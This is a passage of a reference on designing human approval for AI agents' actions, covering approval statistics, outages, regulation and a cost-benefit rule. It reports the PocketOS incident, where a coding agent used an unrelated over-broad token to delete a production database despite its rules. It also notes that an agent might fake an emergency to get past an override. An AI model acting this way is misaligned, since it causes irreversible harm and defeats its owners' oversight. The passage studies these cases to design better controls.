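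No published experiment seems to have compared on-site and remote approvers of agents' requests, so the case for local knowledge rests on individual incidents. These incidents suggest that presence helps when the person checks something the control system can't falsify. A rule that only requires the approver to be in the building would often miss this benefit. A better rule would specify the check, such as requiring the operator to measure the chlorine level by hand and enter the result before approving a new dose.

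### Adding a second approver

If two people each miss one bad request in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same bad request one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). This is a large gain, but independence is hard to achieve.

One reason two approvers may miss the same bad request is that they see the same information. Suppose that one bad request in ten looks so normal on the approval card that nobody could catch it. If each approver misses 20% of bad requests overall, each misses about 11% of the other bad requests. Both then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11% of all bad requests, nearly three times as many as if their mistakes were independent. This problem affected the Bybit signers, who all relied on the same altered page.

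Deference also reduces the gain from adding a second person. If the second person can see that the first has approved, and signs without reading half the time, the pair misses 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, of bad requests. The first person may also relax because someone else will check. If this doubles the first person's miss rate to 40%, the pair misses 24%, which is more than the 20% one careful person would miss alone.

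Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of whether two reviewers' mistakes are independent, although one of the reviewers, the classifier, was a program. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but only six of the 116 it missed, or 5%. If the mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize as dangerous, and adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

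Two approvers are more likely to make independent mistakes if they have different evidence. For a change to the chlorine dose, an operator could test the water at the works while an engineer at the control centre checks the weather, the reservoir and the demand for water. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer. Employing a second approver costs more, and the pair will refuse more good requests than one person would. If each wrongly refuses 2% of good requests and either can block a command, together they will refuse up to 4%.

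An owner can measure how much a second approver helps by sending both approvers the same 200 planted bad requests. If each misses 40 and their misses are independent, about eight requests will get past both. If 24 get past both, the approvers are probably relying on the same information or on each other.

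## Delay, staffing and being locked out

Requiring a second approver, or requiring the operator to test the water first, may stop more bad requests, but it also delays every good one. Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly harm builds up. At Oldsmar, staff had at least a day before the lye would have reached customers. Many control loops respond within seconds, so nobody could approve each adjustment.

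### How long each kind of approval takes

Researchers have timed automatic checks and people already looking at a screen. Timings for phone approvals and site visits are much harder to find, so the table gives assumptions for those.

| Approval | Added delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check by a gateway | About 3.5 milliseconds, plus network time | Kodathala and colleagues' measurements |
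| Person already at the screen | 16 to 39 seconds | Median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment |
| Phone approval | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | Assumption, for someone who is awake and has the phone |
| Key switch at a staffed plant | 10 minutes' walk each way | Accounts of Petro Rabigh |
| Visit to an unstaffed site | 1 to 4 hours | Assumption, in working hours and normal weather |

Suppose a burst main is losing 50 litres of water a second and an agent asks to close a valve. The town loses 15,000 litres during a five-minute phone approval and 720,000 litres during a four-hour site visit. If the agent asks at 3 a.m. and the only approver is asleep, phone approval may be no faster than a site visit.

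### How a queue multiplies the wait

These delays assume that the approver is free. If other requests are waiting, the simplest standard queueing model gives the average time from a request's arrival to its decision as

W = 1/(m − a)

where *m* is the number of requests a reviewer can handle per hour and *a* is the number that arrive per hour. W is in hours and includes the review itself.

A reviewer who needs three minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. If 15 arrive each hour, the average wait is 1/(20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes. If 19 arrive, the average wait is an hour. That is five times as long for 27% more requests, because a reviewer with so little spare time is slow to clear any backlog. Even at 15 requests an hour, about one in 12 takes more than half an hour.

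The model assumes one reviewer who handles requests in order and never takes a break. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary widely, and nobody withdraws a request. The average wait it gives is a long-run figure. If the reviewer started each morning with an empty queue, the workday would end before the average wait reached an hour. If requests arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies.

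Real waits can be shorter or longer than this. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average wait at 19 requests an hour would fall to about 32 minutes. But agents often send requests in bursts. If an agent finishes a plan and submits 20 requests at once, the last one takes an hour even if no other requests arrive.

At 19 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average wait from 60 minutes to about four. Each reviewer would then be busy less than half the time, which a manager may find hard to justify. A lone reviewer could instead cut the wait to about five and a half minutes by spending two minutes on each request rather than three, which appears to have no downside. A long queue therefore gives a reviewer a strong reason to skim, on top of the approval fatigue described earlier.

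A better option is to let urgent requests go first. If they are rare, each waits only for the current review to finish and gets a decision in about six minutes on average. The agent shouldn't decide what counts as urgent, though, because it could then put all its requests at the front.

Site visits have the same problem, but the delays are longer. A technician who needs two hours per visit can make four in an eight-hour shift. With an average of three requests per shift, the formula gives an average wait of eight working hours. The wait could be longer in practice, because a storm can cause faults at a dozen pumping stations on the same night.

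### Facebook's outage, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. The company's own account, Facebook (2021), traces the outage to a command issued during routine maintenance, which was meant to assess spare capacity on the network between its data centres but cut all the connections instead. A bug kept an automatic audit tool from blocking the command. The servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook then withdrew their own routes, as they were designed to do whenever they lost contact with the data centres.

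Engineers could not repair this remotely because both the normal network and the out-of-band network were down. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where its own security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even on site. Bisnow repeats a second-hand claim from an unnamed insider that the people with physical access were not the ones who knew what to do.

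Facebook doesn't say how much of the six-hour outage was due to these protections. Engineers also spent time diagnosing the problem and restoring services gradually, since a sudden rise in power use could have damaged equipment. Physical security therefore delayed recovery by at most six hours. Facebook's engineers still thought the slower recovery was worth it, because the protections help every day and such outages should be rare. That seems reasonable for a social network, but a hospital might decide differently.

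Human approval would probably not have prevented the outage. The command was meant to take a measurement, so a second engineer would have had little reason to refuse it. The emergency network also failed along with the network it was there to repair, which is the more useful lesson for approval gates. An approval app that needs the company's login server can fail in the same way, and so can a key switch in a room that opens only with a networked badge. The owner should list everything an approval depends on and check that each item would still work in the emergencies when staff would need it.

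### The CrowdStrike failure, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its security software on customers' computers, crashing Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

The same day, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) announced that the company had deployed a fix, but this did not restore machines that had already crashed and could not start properly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* reports that someone had to manually restart each one in safe mode, a limited way of starting Windows, and remove the defective file. Microsoft released a tool that automated the steps, but according to Microsoft's *KB5042429*, it ran from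 boot media, typically a USB drive that someone has to plug in.

In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a CrowdStrike senior vice president told Congress that the company introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July and that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. The airline Delta recovered particularly slowly. Its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers manually and that the outage cost $500 million in five days, according to Texas Public Radio's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). Fortune's *Delta shares bounce back after airline reveals 380 million hit from CrowdStrike* (2024) reports roughly 7,000 cancelled flights and $380 million in lost revenue, a narrower measure than total cost.

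If we assume each reset takes 15 minutes, 40,000 resets would take 10,000 hours, or a week's work for 250 people.

Staff had to go to the machines because they had no other way to access them, not because a security rule required it, so neither this failure nor Facebook's is direct evidence of the burden of an approval policy. But a company that required on-site approval for every repair would be choosing to depend on such visits. The need for hands-on work did the most damage when thousands of machines failed together, which is also when an organisation has the fewest people to spare.

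Requiring local approval for each update would have kept CrowdStrike's faulty one from reaching millions of machines at once. But the company sends these updates often to protect against new attacks, and local approval would have delayed that protection. It now releases such updates to successively larger groups of machines instead, watching for problems before continuing. An agent that manages thousands of devices could work the same way, for example by changing ten, checking that they still run and then moving on to a hundred. This limits the damage from a mistake without sending anyone to a site.

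### Stopping a process and starting it again

Owners can avoid much of the harm from delay by treating commands differently depending on whether they make a process safer or riskier. Closing a chemical valve or stopping a pump usually makes a process safer, so it should usually need no approval. Reopening the valve can wait for approval. The shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 shows why this rule makes sense and where it has limits.

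The Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Blount (2021), the company's chief executive, gives its account of the shutdown in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network. The control centre's supervisor ordered a halt because nobody knew whether the malicious software had reached the systems that run the pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5.55 and by 6.10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles had stopped.

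Everyone at Colonial, including operators in the field, had authority to stop work they thought unsafe. Even so, almost an hour passed between the discovery of the note and the start of the shutdown. The shutdown would presumably have started even later if the supervisor had needed an executive's approval.

Restarting the pipeline took far longer than stopping it. Workers ran some local lines manually within hours, but Colonial only began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline and collected readings by hand while the control systems were out of use. Meanwhile, drivers on the East Coast faced panic buying and fuel shortages.

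Blount calls the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", and it is hard to disagree given what the supervisor knew that morning. But being free to shut down a pipeline is much less valuable if nobody has practised restarting it, and the pipeline regulator, PHMSA, criticised Colonial's preparation. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* reports the regulator's allegations that Colonial had not tested its communication plan for manual operation at six locations, and that its "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart could have put the pipeline at greater risk.

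Giving an agent the same freedom as Colonial's employees would be risky. An agent that mistook a harmless file for a ransom note could cause days of shortages, and an attacker with no access to the pipeline could plant such a file. The owner could let the agent stop one pump or isolate one section, but require a person's approval to halt the whole system.

Some processes also have no safe way to stop. A town can't go without water for long, and the glass in a furnace hardens if the furnace cools. For such equipment, the safe state may be to keep running at the last settings a person approved.

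### An agent that decides whether to reboot a live process

Cyberattacks make the choice between stopping and continuing harder, because waiting gives the intruder more time. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to make this choice without human approval. The agent is a small neural network, not a language model, and it learned by trial and error in a simulation.

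The agent defends a software replica of a plant with two operator screens, an engineering workstation, and two PLCs that each control a water tank. Every 30 seconds it receives counts of the data packets moving between parts of the network. It can't see the intruder, so it must infer from these counts how far an attack has progressed. It can then do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new login details and a new network address. This removes the intruder but can interrupt the plant's work.

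In the model's shortest attack, the intruder scans the network, examines a computer, breaks into it, learns how it controls the tanks, and tampers with one. These five steps take two and a half minutes at 30 seconds each. A reviewer with an average queue of 12 minutes would usually respond too late. However, the attack's speed comes from the model's fixed time steps, and Le and Stadler acknowledge that real attacks and defences take varying amounts of time.

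In 20 trials against each of three types of attacker, the agent's best version performed almost as well as one that could see the intruder's exact position. The researchers scored performance in penalty points, with lower totals being better, and chose the point values themselves. A tampered tank adds 10 points for each 30-second period, while resetting a tank's process adds 3 and resetting everything adds 12. With these values, resetting a tank is worthwhile if there is more than about a 30% chance that it will prevent even one period of tampering. If resetting the process added 300 points, perhaps because a real plant would need a day to restart, the agent ought to wait for much stronger evidence.

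Le and Stadler leave operational safety for future work, so their model doesn't include reboots that cause accidents. They also tested the agent only against active attackers. In a real plant, most days have no intruder, and every reset on those days is a pure loss. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the best version relies on a description of how its attacker behaves. A real intruder may not fit that description.

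The experiment is good evidence that software can respond within the time an attack allows, but it doesn't show that a plant should let it reboot equipment unsupervised. Pogorelec suggests using the same estimates to show staff how likely it is that an intruder has taken over each computer. An owner who can't wait for a full review could have the agent announce a reset and carry it out unless an operator objects within 60 seconds. This suits a computer that the process can run without for a few minutes, but an operator's silence is a poor reason to let the agent act on the process itself.

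### What European payment data show

No industrial study compares the harm that approvals prevent with the delay they cause. The best-measured comparison is strong customer authentication, which European law requires for many electronic payments. The customer has to give two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a registered phone. (The rule that ties each code to an amount and payee, described earlier, is part of the same system.)

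The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In 2024, card payments within the EEA made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. For card payments to recipients outside the EEA, the fraud rate without strong authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

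Credit transfers show the reverse, with more fraud among authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks apply the check to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, are of little interest to a thief.

The same selection affects the card figures, so they don't isolate the effect of authentication. Banks and shops choose which payments to exempt, and thieves respond by looking for payments without the check. If a thief moves from an authenticated payment to an exempt one, the gap between the two fraud rates widens even though total fraud stays the same. EBA (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA. Those payments also differ in other ways, including how well banks in different countries cooperate, so the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to authentication.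 A fair test would apply the check to randomly chosen payments of the same kind.

The exemptions from strong authentication cover contactless payments in shops, small online payments, regular payments to the same recipient, payments to recipients the customer has listed as trusted, and payments at machines such as toll gates. A bank with a low fraud rate can also exempt remote payments of up to €500 that its software scores as low-risk. As a result, only 40% of electronic card payments used strong authentication in 2024, but these made up about 64% of the money spent, so the check mostly applies to payments where an error would be expensive.

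Remote card payments that banks exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of about 0.08% to 0.09%, compared with 0.033% for all card payments. Remote payments attract more fraud than payments in shops, so the risk scoring may still be good. The rate for remote card payments ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, depending on the reason for skipping the check. A bank that uses an exemption becomes liable for unauthorised payments, which gives it a reason to choose carefully. A company could similarly charge losses from an agent's unapproved actions to the department that asked for the exemption.

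The EBA and ECB do not report how many honest payments failed or how many customers gave up during authentication, and reliable figures are hard to find elsewhere. Without them, nobody can tell from the fraud figures whether authentication is worthwhile. Card fraud of 0.033% amounts to €3.30 for every €10,000 spent. Suppose authentication prevents another €3.30 of fraud but causes 1% of honest payments to fail, disrupting €100 of purchases. It is still worthwhile if a failed purchase costs everyone involved less than 3.3% of its price, which is plausible when the customer can simply try again. Similarly, the owner of an approval gate can't tell whether it is worthwhile by counting the bad commands it stopped without also counting the good ones it delayed.

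Authentication also does little when a thief persuades the customer to make the payment. Such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, and the EBA and the ECB suggest this may be partly because some banks treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised. Operators who approve an agent's misleading request could be blamed in the same way.

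### Sites and people that the rule leaves out

Someone has to be available to approve the action. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts, before holidays and sickness. Few water companies could afford that at every pumping station. Most would have to rely on a travelling technician, or on someone who lives nearby and can check a gauge and turn a key. The person nearby would get there faster but may not understand the request. Facebook apparently had a similar problem, where the people with physical access lacked the necessary knowledge. A phone call to an engineer would help, if the engineer has information from somewhere other than the agent.

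Requiring two approvers reduces availability. If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If any two out of three people can approve, enough of them are reachable about 97% of the time. Holidays and storms tend to affect everyone at once, so the real figure for two out of three would be lower.

Physical authorization can also exclude disabled staff. A wheelchair user may be unable to reach a key switch high on a cabinet, a blind engineer can't read a hardware wallet's screen, and some people have no fingerprint that a sensor can read. Many countries require employers to make reasonable adjustments, but these shouldn't create an easier route that an agent could also use. For example, a phone's accessibility tools can let other software read the screen. A separate device with tactile buttons that reads the request aloud through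 headphones would keep the protection. In some jobs, one person could also approve the action remotely on a trusted device while a colleague operates the switch.

Approval devices get lost, broken or left at home, and a key without a backup, like Countersign's, is lost with the phone. The simplest precaution is to enrol two devices in advance and lock one in a safe at the site. Otherwise the company has to replace the device, and if a caller can persuade the help desk to enrol a new phone, an attacker doesn't need to steal the old one. Replacement should require at least as much proof as the most dangerous action the device can approve, though this makes it slow.

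### Emergency overrides

Most approval systems need an override because approvers and devices will sometimes be unavailable. The override might be a sealed key in the control room that lets the operator on duty send one command without the usual approval. Without an official override, staff will probably create an unofficial one, such as a shared password or a spare security key left in a drawer.

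An override can easily become the usual route. Suppose normal approval takes an hour and the override takes two minutes. An operator first uses the override for a real emergency, then for a fault that would be expensive to leave for an hour, then to finish a job before the end of a shift. Nothing goes wrong, because most requests are harmless, and new staff learn the override as the way to get things done. Technicians at Petro Rabigh seem to have slipped into a similar habit with the key they left in the program position, and CISA's warning about unofficial connections describes the same response to slow access.

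A few features make this less likely. The override should cover one command or a short period and then expire, because people forget to switch things back. It should immediately alert someone outside the shift, and the operator should have to explain it afterwards. The agent should not be able to trigger it. An agent trying to get past the gate could still report a false emergency, or let a tank run low until a real one developed, so the operator should check an instrument that the agent can't influence before breaking the seal.

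Staff also need to practise for outages. Facebook regularly runs drills in which it takes services or whole data centres offline, and it credited them for its smooth restart after the 2021 outage, although it had never rehearsed losing its entire network. A plant could switch off its approval service for an hour twice a year to check whether the operators can still run the process safely.

The number of overrides is a useful measure of how well the rule works. If a plant has about two real emergencies a year and its log shows 30 overrides, staff used most of them because normal approval was too slow. Punishing the operators would probably just lead them to stop logging their overrides. The owner would do better to add a reviewer, or to stop requiring approval for the commands where staff most often bypass it.

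## Deciding which actions need which approval

An owner who drops the approvals that staff keep bypassing still has to decide which ones to keep. Governments broadly agree that a person should approve an agent's most dangerous actions, but they say much less about how or where that person should give approval.

### What governments and AWS recommend

The most relevant advice for a plant is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued in December 2025 with eight other agencies, including Australia's. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it updates control logic itself, CISA wants a person to step in at points set by safety thresholds, readings from alternative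 sensors or changes of state.

Under this wording, an AI could load new logic without anyone approving that particular change, as long as a person was involved whenever it crossed a threshold. The FBI's advice on mode switches is stricter, because a Rockwell controller in the run position does not accept new logic until someone turns its key.

CISA's voluntary guidance also recommends that plants be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set the performance level that triggers the fallback, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It wants staff to learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel. Somebody has to be near the equipment to do that, but the guidance doesn't say that the approver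 must be.

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on agents, from May 2026, recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before agents carry them out. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. Examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. The guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave few high-impact actions to approve. The two recommendations are consistent if approval is mainly meant to stop agents from going beyond those tasks. The guidance doesn't specify a channel for approval, but it recommends regularly testing whether agents can bypass it.

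The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August 2026, after an agent made an irreversible change to a booking without approval. NIST is at an earlier stage, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine how to trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated the authority. Tracing would help assign responsibility after a bad command but wouldn't prevent the command.

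The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The rule requires oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to override the system and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They don't have to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exemptions for police and border control.

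These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July moved the date for critical infrastructure, among other uses, to 2 December 2027. Under *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The duties may not cover every agent at a waterworks. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the water supply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as a narrow gateway, because a system must meet all of several conditions. A utility that bought an agent to save chemicals might argue that the agent isn't a safety component, although a wrong dose would be just as harmful.

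Amazon's cloud business gives the most specific advice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and calls for stricter approval, such as several reviewers or an out-of-band channel, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. But AWS also accepts a single reviewer for these actions if the company's policy does, so the top tier can be the same as the one below it. AWS suggests email as one way to reach reviewers, but NIST doesn't count email as out-of-band.

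| Guidance | Force | A person's approval? | A separate channel? | Physical presence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners on AI in OT | Voluntary | Intervention points where AI controls equipment | No | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners on agents | Voluntary | Yes, before high-impact actions | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest | Power to override and stop; two people for biometric matches | No | No |
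| AWS | A vendor's advice | Yes, for changes, with stricter approval for riskier ones | As one option | No |

None of the four calls for anyone to be on site. A company could follow all of them by putting an approval button on the same computer as the agent.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

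The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent's single command deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too.

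The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. The explanation is plausible, though, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

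When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered everything. He also explains why a single command was enough to cause the deletion. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same request through the API, the interface for software, got an immediate deletion. A customer had already run into this gap on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support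 thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane says that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make this choice clear. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. Crane needed one limited to managing domains, which Abdelwahab doesn't list as an option.

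### Limits and undo instead of approvals

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. But an agent can type the name, and one with access to its owner's inbox could also answer the email.

Railway chose a delay. Since 1 May, deletions through the API have also been reversible for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab's general principle is to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. A delay has advantages over approval. Automated scripts use the same API with nobody watching, and compulsory approval would stop them, whereas a delay lets them continue. The delay also applies to deletions that a tired approver would have allowed. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamping, and the Australian Signals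 Directorate advises putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The window would have saved PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, with nearly two days left. A less obvious deletion on a Friday evening might go unnoticed until the window had closed. This kind of delay also cannot retrieve customer data that an agent has sent to a stranger, or remove chlorine that is already in the water mains.

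In the best version of this argument, owners use limits and undo wherever they work, and require a person's approval only for actions that nobody can reverse and for changes to the limits themselves. If an agent can shorten the 48-hour undo window or raise its own spending cap, requiring approval for those changes matters more than requiring it for any single deletion.

### A rule for choosing

The following rule is this reference's own, and no agency has endorsed it. An approval is worth requiring when

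p × d × L > c + q × H

where

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong,
- *d* is the share of wrong actions that the approval stops,
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead,
- *c* is the cost of each approval, including good actions refused by mistake,
- *q* is the chance that the action is urgent, and
- *H* is the harm that the delay does if it is.

Without approval, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. With approval, a share 1 − *d* of wrong actions still gets through, and the owner also pays for the approver and the delay. The left side of the rule is the loss that approval avoids, and the right side is the cost of approval. *L* should be the loss that remains after interlocks, backups and undo.

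Suppose a wrong action would cost $2 million and phone approval stops half of wrong actions. Each approval costs $50, plus an average of $10 in harm from delay (a 1% chance that the action is urgent, times $1,000 of harm if it is). Phone approval is worth its cost if *p*, the chance that the action is wrong, is above 60/(0.5 × 2,000,000), or 0.00006, which is about 1 in 17,000.

On-site approval stops 90% of wrong actions. It costs $400, plus an average of $200 from delay, because waiting does $20,000 of harm when the action is urgent. It is better than no approval when the probability that the action is wrong is above about 0.00033, or one in 3,000. Compared with phone approval, it costs another $540 and stops another 40% of wrong actions, so it is the better choice only when that probability is above 540/(0.4 × 2,000,000), or about 0.00068.

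| Chance that the action is wrong | Net benefit of phone approval | Net benefit of on-site approval | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | −$30 | −$546 | No approval |
| 0.0002 | $140 | −$240 | Phone |
| 0.0005 | $440 | $300 | Phone |
| 0.001 | $940 | $1,200 | On site |

At 0.0005, someone who compared on-site approval only with doing nothing would send a technician and be $140 worse off than with a phone call.

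All these figures are illustrative, and the values of *d* are the least certain. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If phone approvers did no better, phone approval would be worthwhile only above 0.00022. The 90% figure for on-site approval assumes that the approver checks something the control system can't falsify. If they just read the operator screen and *d* is 0.3, on-site approval costs ten times as much as phone approval and stops fewer wrong actions.

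If every wrong command comes from an attacker who can also answer the request on the approver's phone, *d* is zero and phone approval is never worthwhile, however large the loss. On-site approval is still worthwhile above 0.00033, as before. Usually only some wrong commands would come from such an attacker. If 60% do, phone approval stops half of the other 40%, so *d* is 0.2. Phone approval is then worthwhile above 0.00015, and on-site approval becomes the better choice above about 0.00039 instead of 0.00068. An attack also raises *p*, because an intruder issues wrong commands on purpose. An estimate based on the agent's ordinary mistakes would leave this out.

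Remote approval on a trusted device that the attacker can't reach would keep its *d* without requiring anyone to travel. The case for on-site approval is therefore strongest where the owner has no such device, or where the approver has to look at the equipment.

### An agent at a water utility

An agent at an unstaffed waterworks might read plant data, adjust the chlorine dose within fixed limits and load new controller logic. Requiring approval for these actions has the same drawbacks as above, except where an action is more likely to be urgent.

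| Action | *p* | *L* | Net benefit by phone | Net benefit on site | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the dose within the limits | 0.001 | $5,000 | −$57.50 | −$595.50 | No approval |
| Change the dose beyond the limits after a storm | 0.05 | $200,000 | $4,450 | −$1,400 | Phone |
| Load new controller logic | 0.005 | $2 million | $4,940 | $8,400 | On site |

Reading isn't in the table because it changes nothing at the plant, and a one-way link can supply the data. However, CISA distinguishes short-lived measurements, such as pressures, from engineering records, such as network and logic diagrams, which stay useful to an attacker for years. The agent can read the measurements freely, but it should get the records only if its work requires them.

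Within the limits, the agent might change the dose 100 times a day. Phone approval would cost $6,000 a day and prevent about $250 of losses. The $5,000 loss assumes that an independent analyser catches a bad dose before the water leaves the works. Without the analyser, an underdose after heavy rain could make people ill and cost $2 million. On-site approval for every change would then be the best option under the rule, but it is impractical at 100 changes a day. Phone approval would still bring a net benefit of $940 per change. But the agent would make a dangerous change about every ten days, and approvers who caught half of these would still let one through about every 20 days. The owner should install the analyser or take the job away from the agent.

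CISA's warning about language models applies here too. CISA defines safety to include systems that deliver chemical agents, so choosing a chlorine dose probably counts as a safety decision. A cautious utility would let conventional control calculate the dose and let the agent make only small adjustments to it. If the analyser showed too little chlorine, the plant would automatically drop the agent's adjustment.

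A request to go beyond the limits is different because it usually comes when conditions are changing quickly. The table assumes an even chance that it is urgent. The expected harm from waiting for a technician is then $10,000, more than the $9,000 the visit would save, so it is better to phone an engineer who can see the analyser's reading. If someone were already at the works, on-site approval would cost about as much as phone approval and stop more mistakes.

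New logic is rarely urgent, and the agent might load it ten times a year. On-site approval would cost $5,400 a year more than phone approval. That is worth it if bad logic turns up at least once in about 1,500 loads, or once in 150 years at this rate. The technician should compare the file with a trusted copy before turning the mode switch, because turning the key allows the agent to load whatever it sends.

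### A coding agent with production credentials

The first question for an agent like the one at PocketOS is whether it needs the action at all. It was working in staging and had no reason to delete anything in production. Keeping the token off that computer would have taken almost no effort and would have worked however the agent behaved.

Some systems limit an agent to what its user may do. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a scientific computing platform that does this and also has approval controls for actions that change something. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would have done little to protect PocketOS, because its owner was allowed to delete the database.

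Even if the agent needs production access, most of its work needs no approval. Editing code, for example, needs none because staff can restore a saved version. Deploying a change to customers may deserve a review, and Railway already lets users inspect staged changes before they take effect. Requests to delete a production volume are rare and suspicious. Suppose one such request in ten is wrong and the loss would be $200,000. Phone approval would then save $10,000 on average and cost $60.

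The 48-hour undo window might reduce the loss to $2,000 for an hour's interruption. Phone approval would then save $100, which is just enough to justify its cost. If only one request in 20 were wrong, it would save $50, which is not enough. Undo can therefore replace approval here if someone notices the mistake in time. On-site approval isn't meaningful for a volume in Railway's data centre.

Railway would have to enforce the approval requirement itself, because the token worked from any computer and the agent had already ignored the rules in Cursor. Railway would also have to look up the volume and tell the approver that it held PocketOS's live database and all its backups. An approver who saw only the volume's identification code could easily have made the same guess as the agent.

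### When nobody knows how often the agent is wrong

Owners will seldom know *p*. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate of bad logic is below 0.00068, the water utility would need about 4,400 loads without an error, which would take 440 years. It should assume that the rate is above the threshold and send the technician.

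The dose changes within limits are much easier to judge. Phone approval would be worthwhile there only if more than one change in 42 were wrong. If the changes were independent, 125 without an error would be enough to rule that out, and the agent makes that many in little more than a day. But changes made on the same dry day aren't independent, and they are little evidence of how the agent would perform in a November storm. The utility could have the agent propose doses for a year while conventional control runs the plant, then compare the two sets of doses. It would need to repeat at least part of this trial whenever the agent's model changed.

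### When harm comes in small steps

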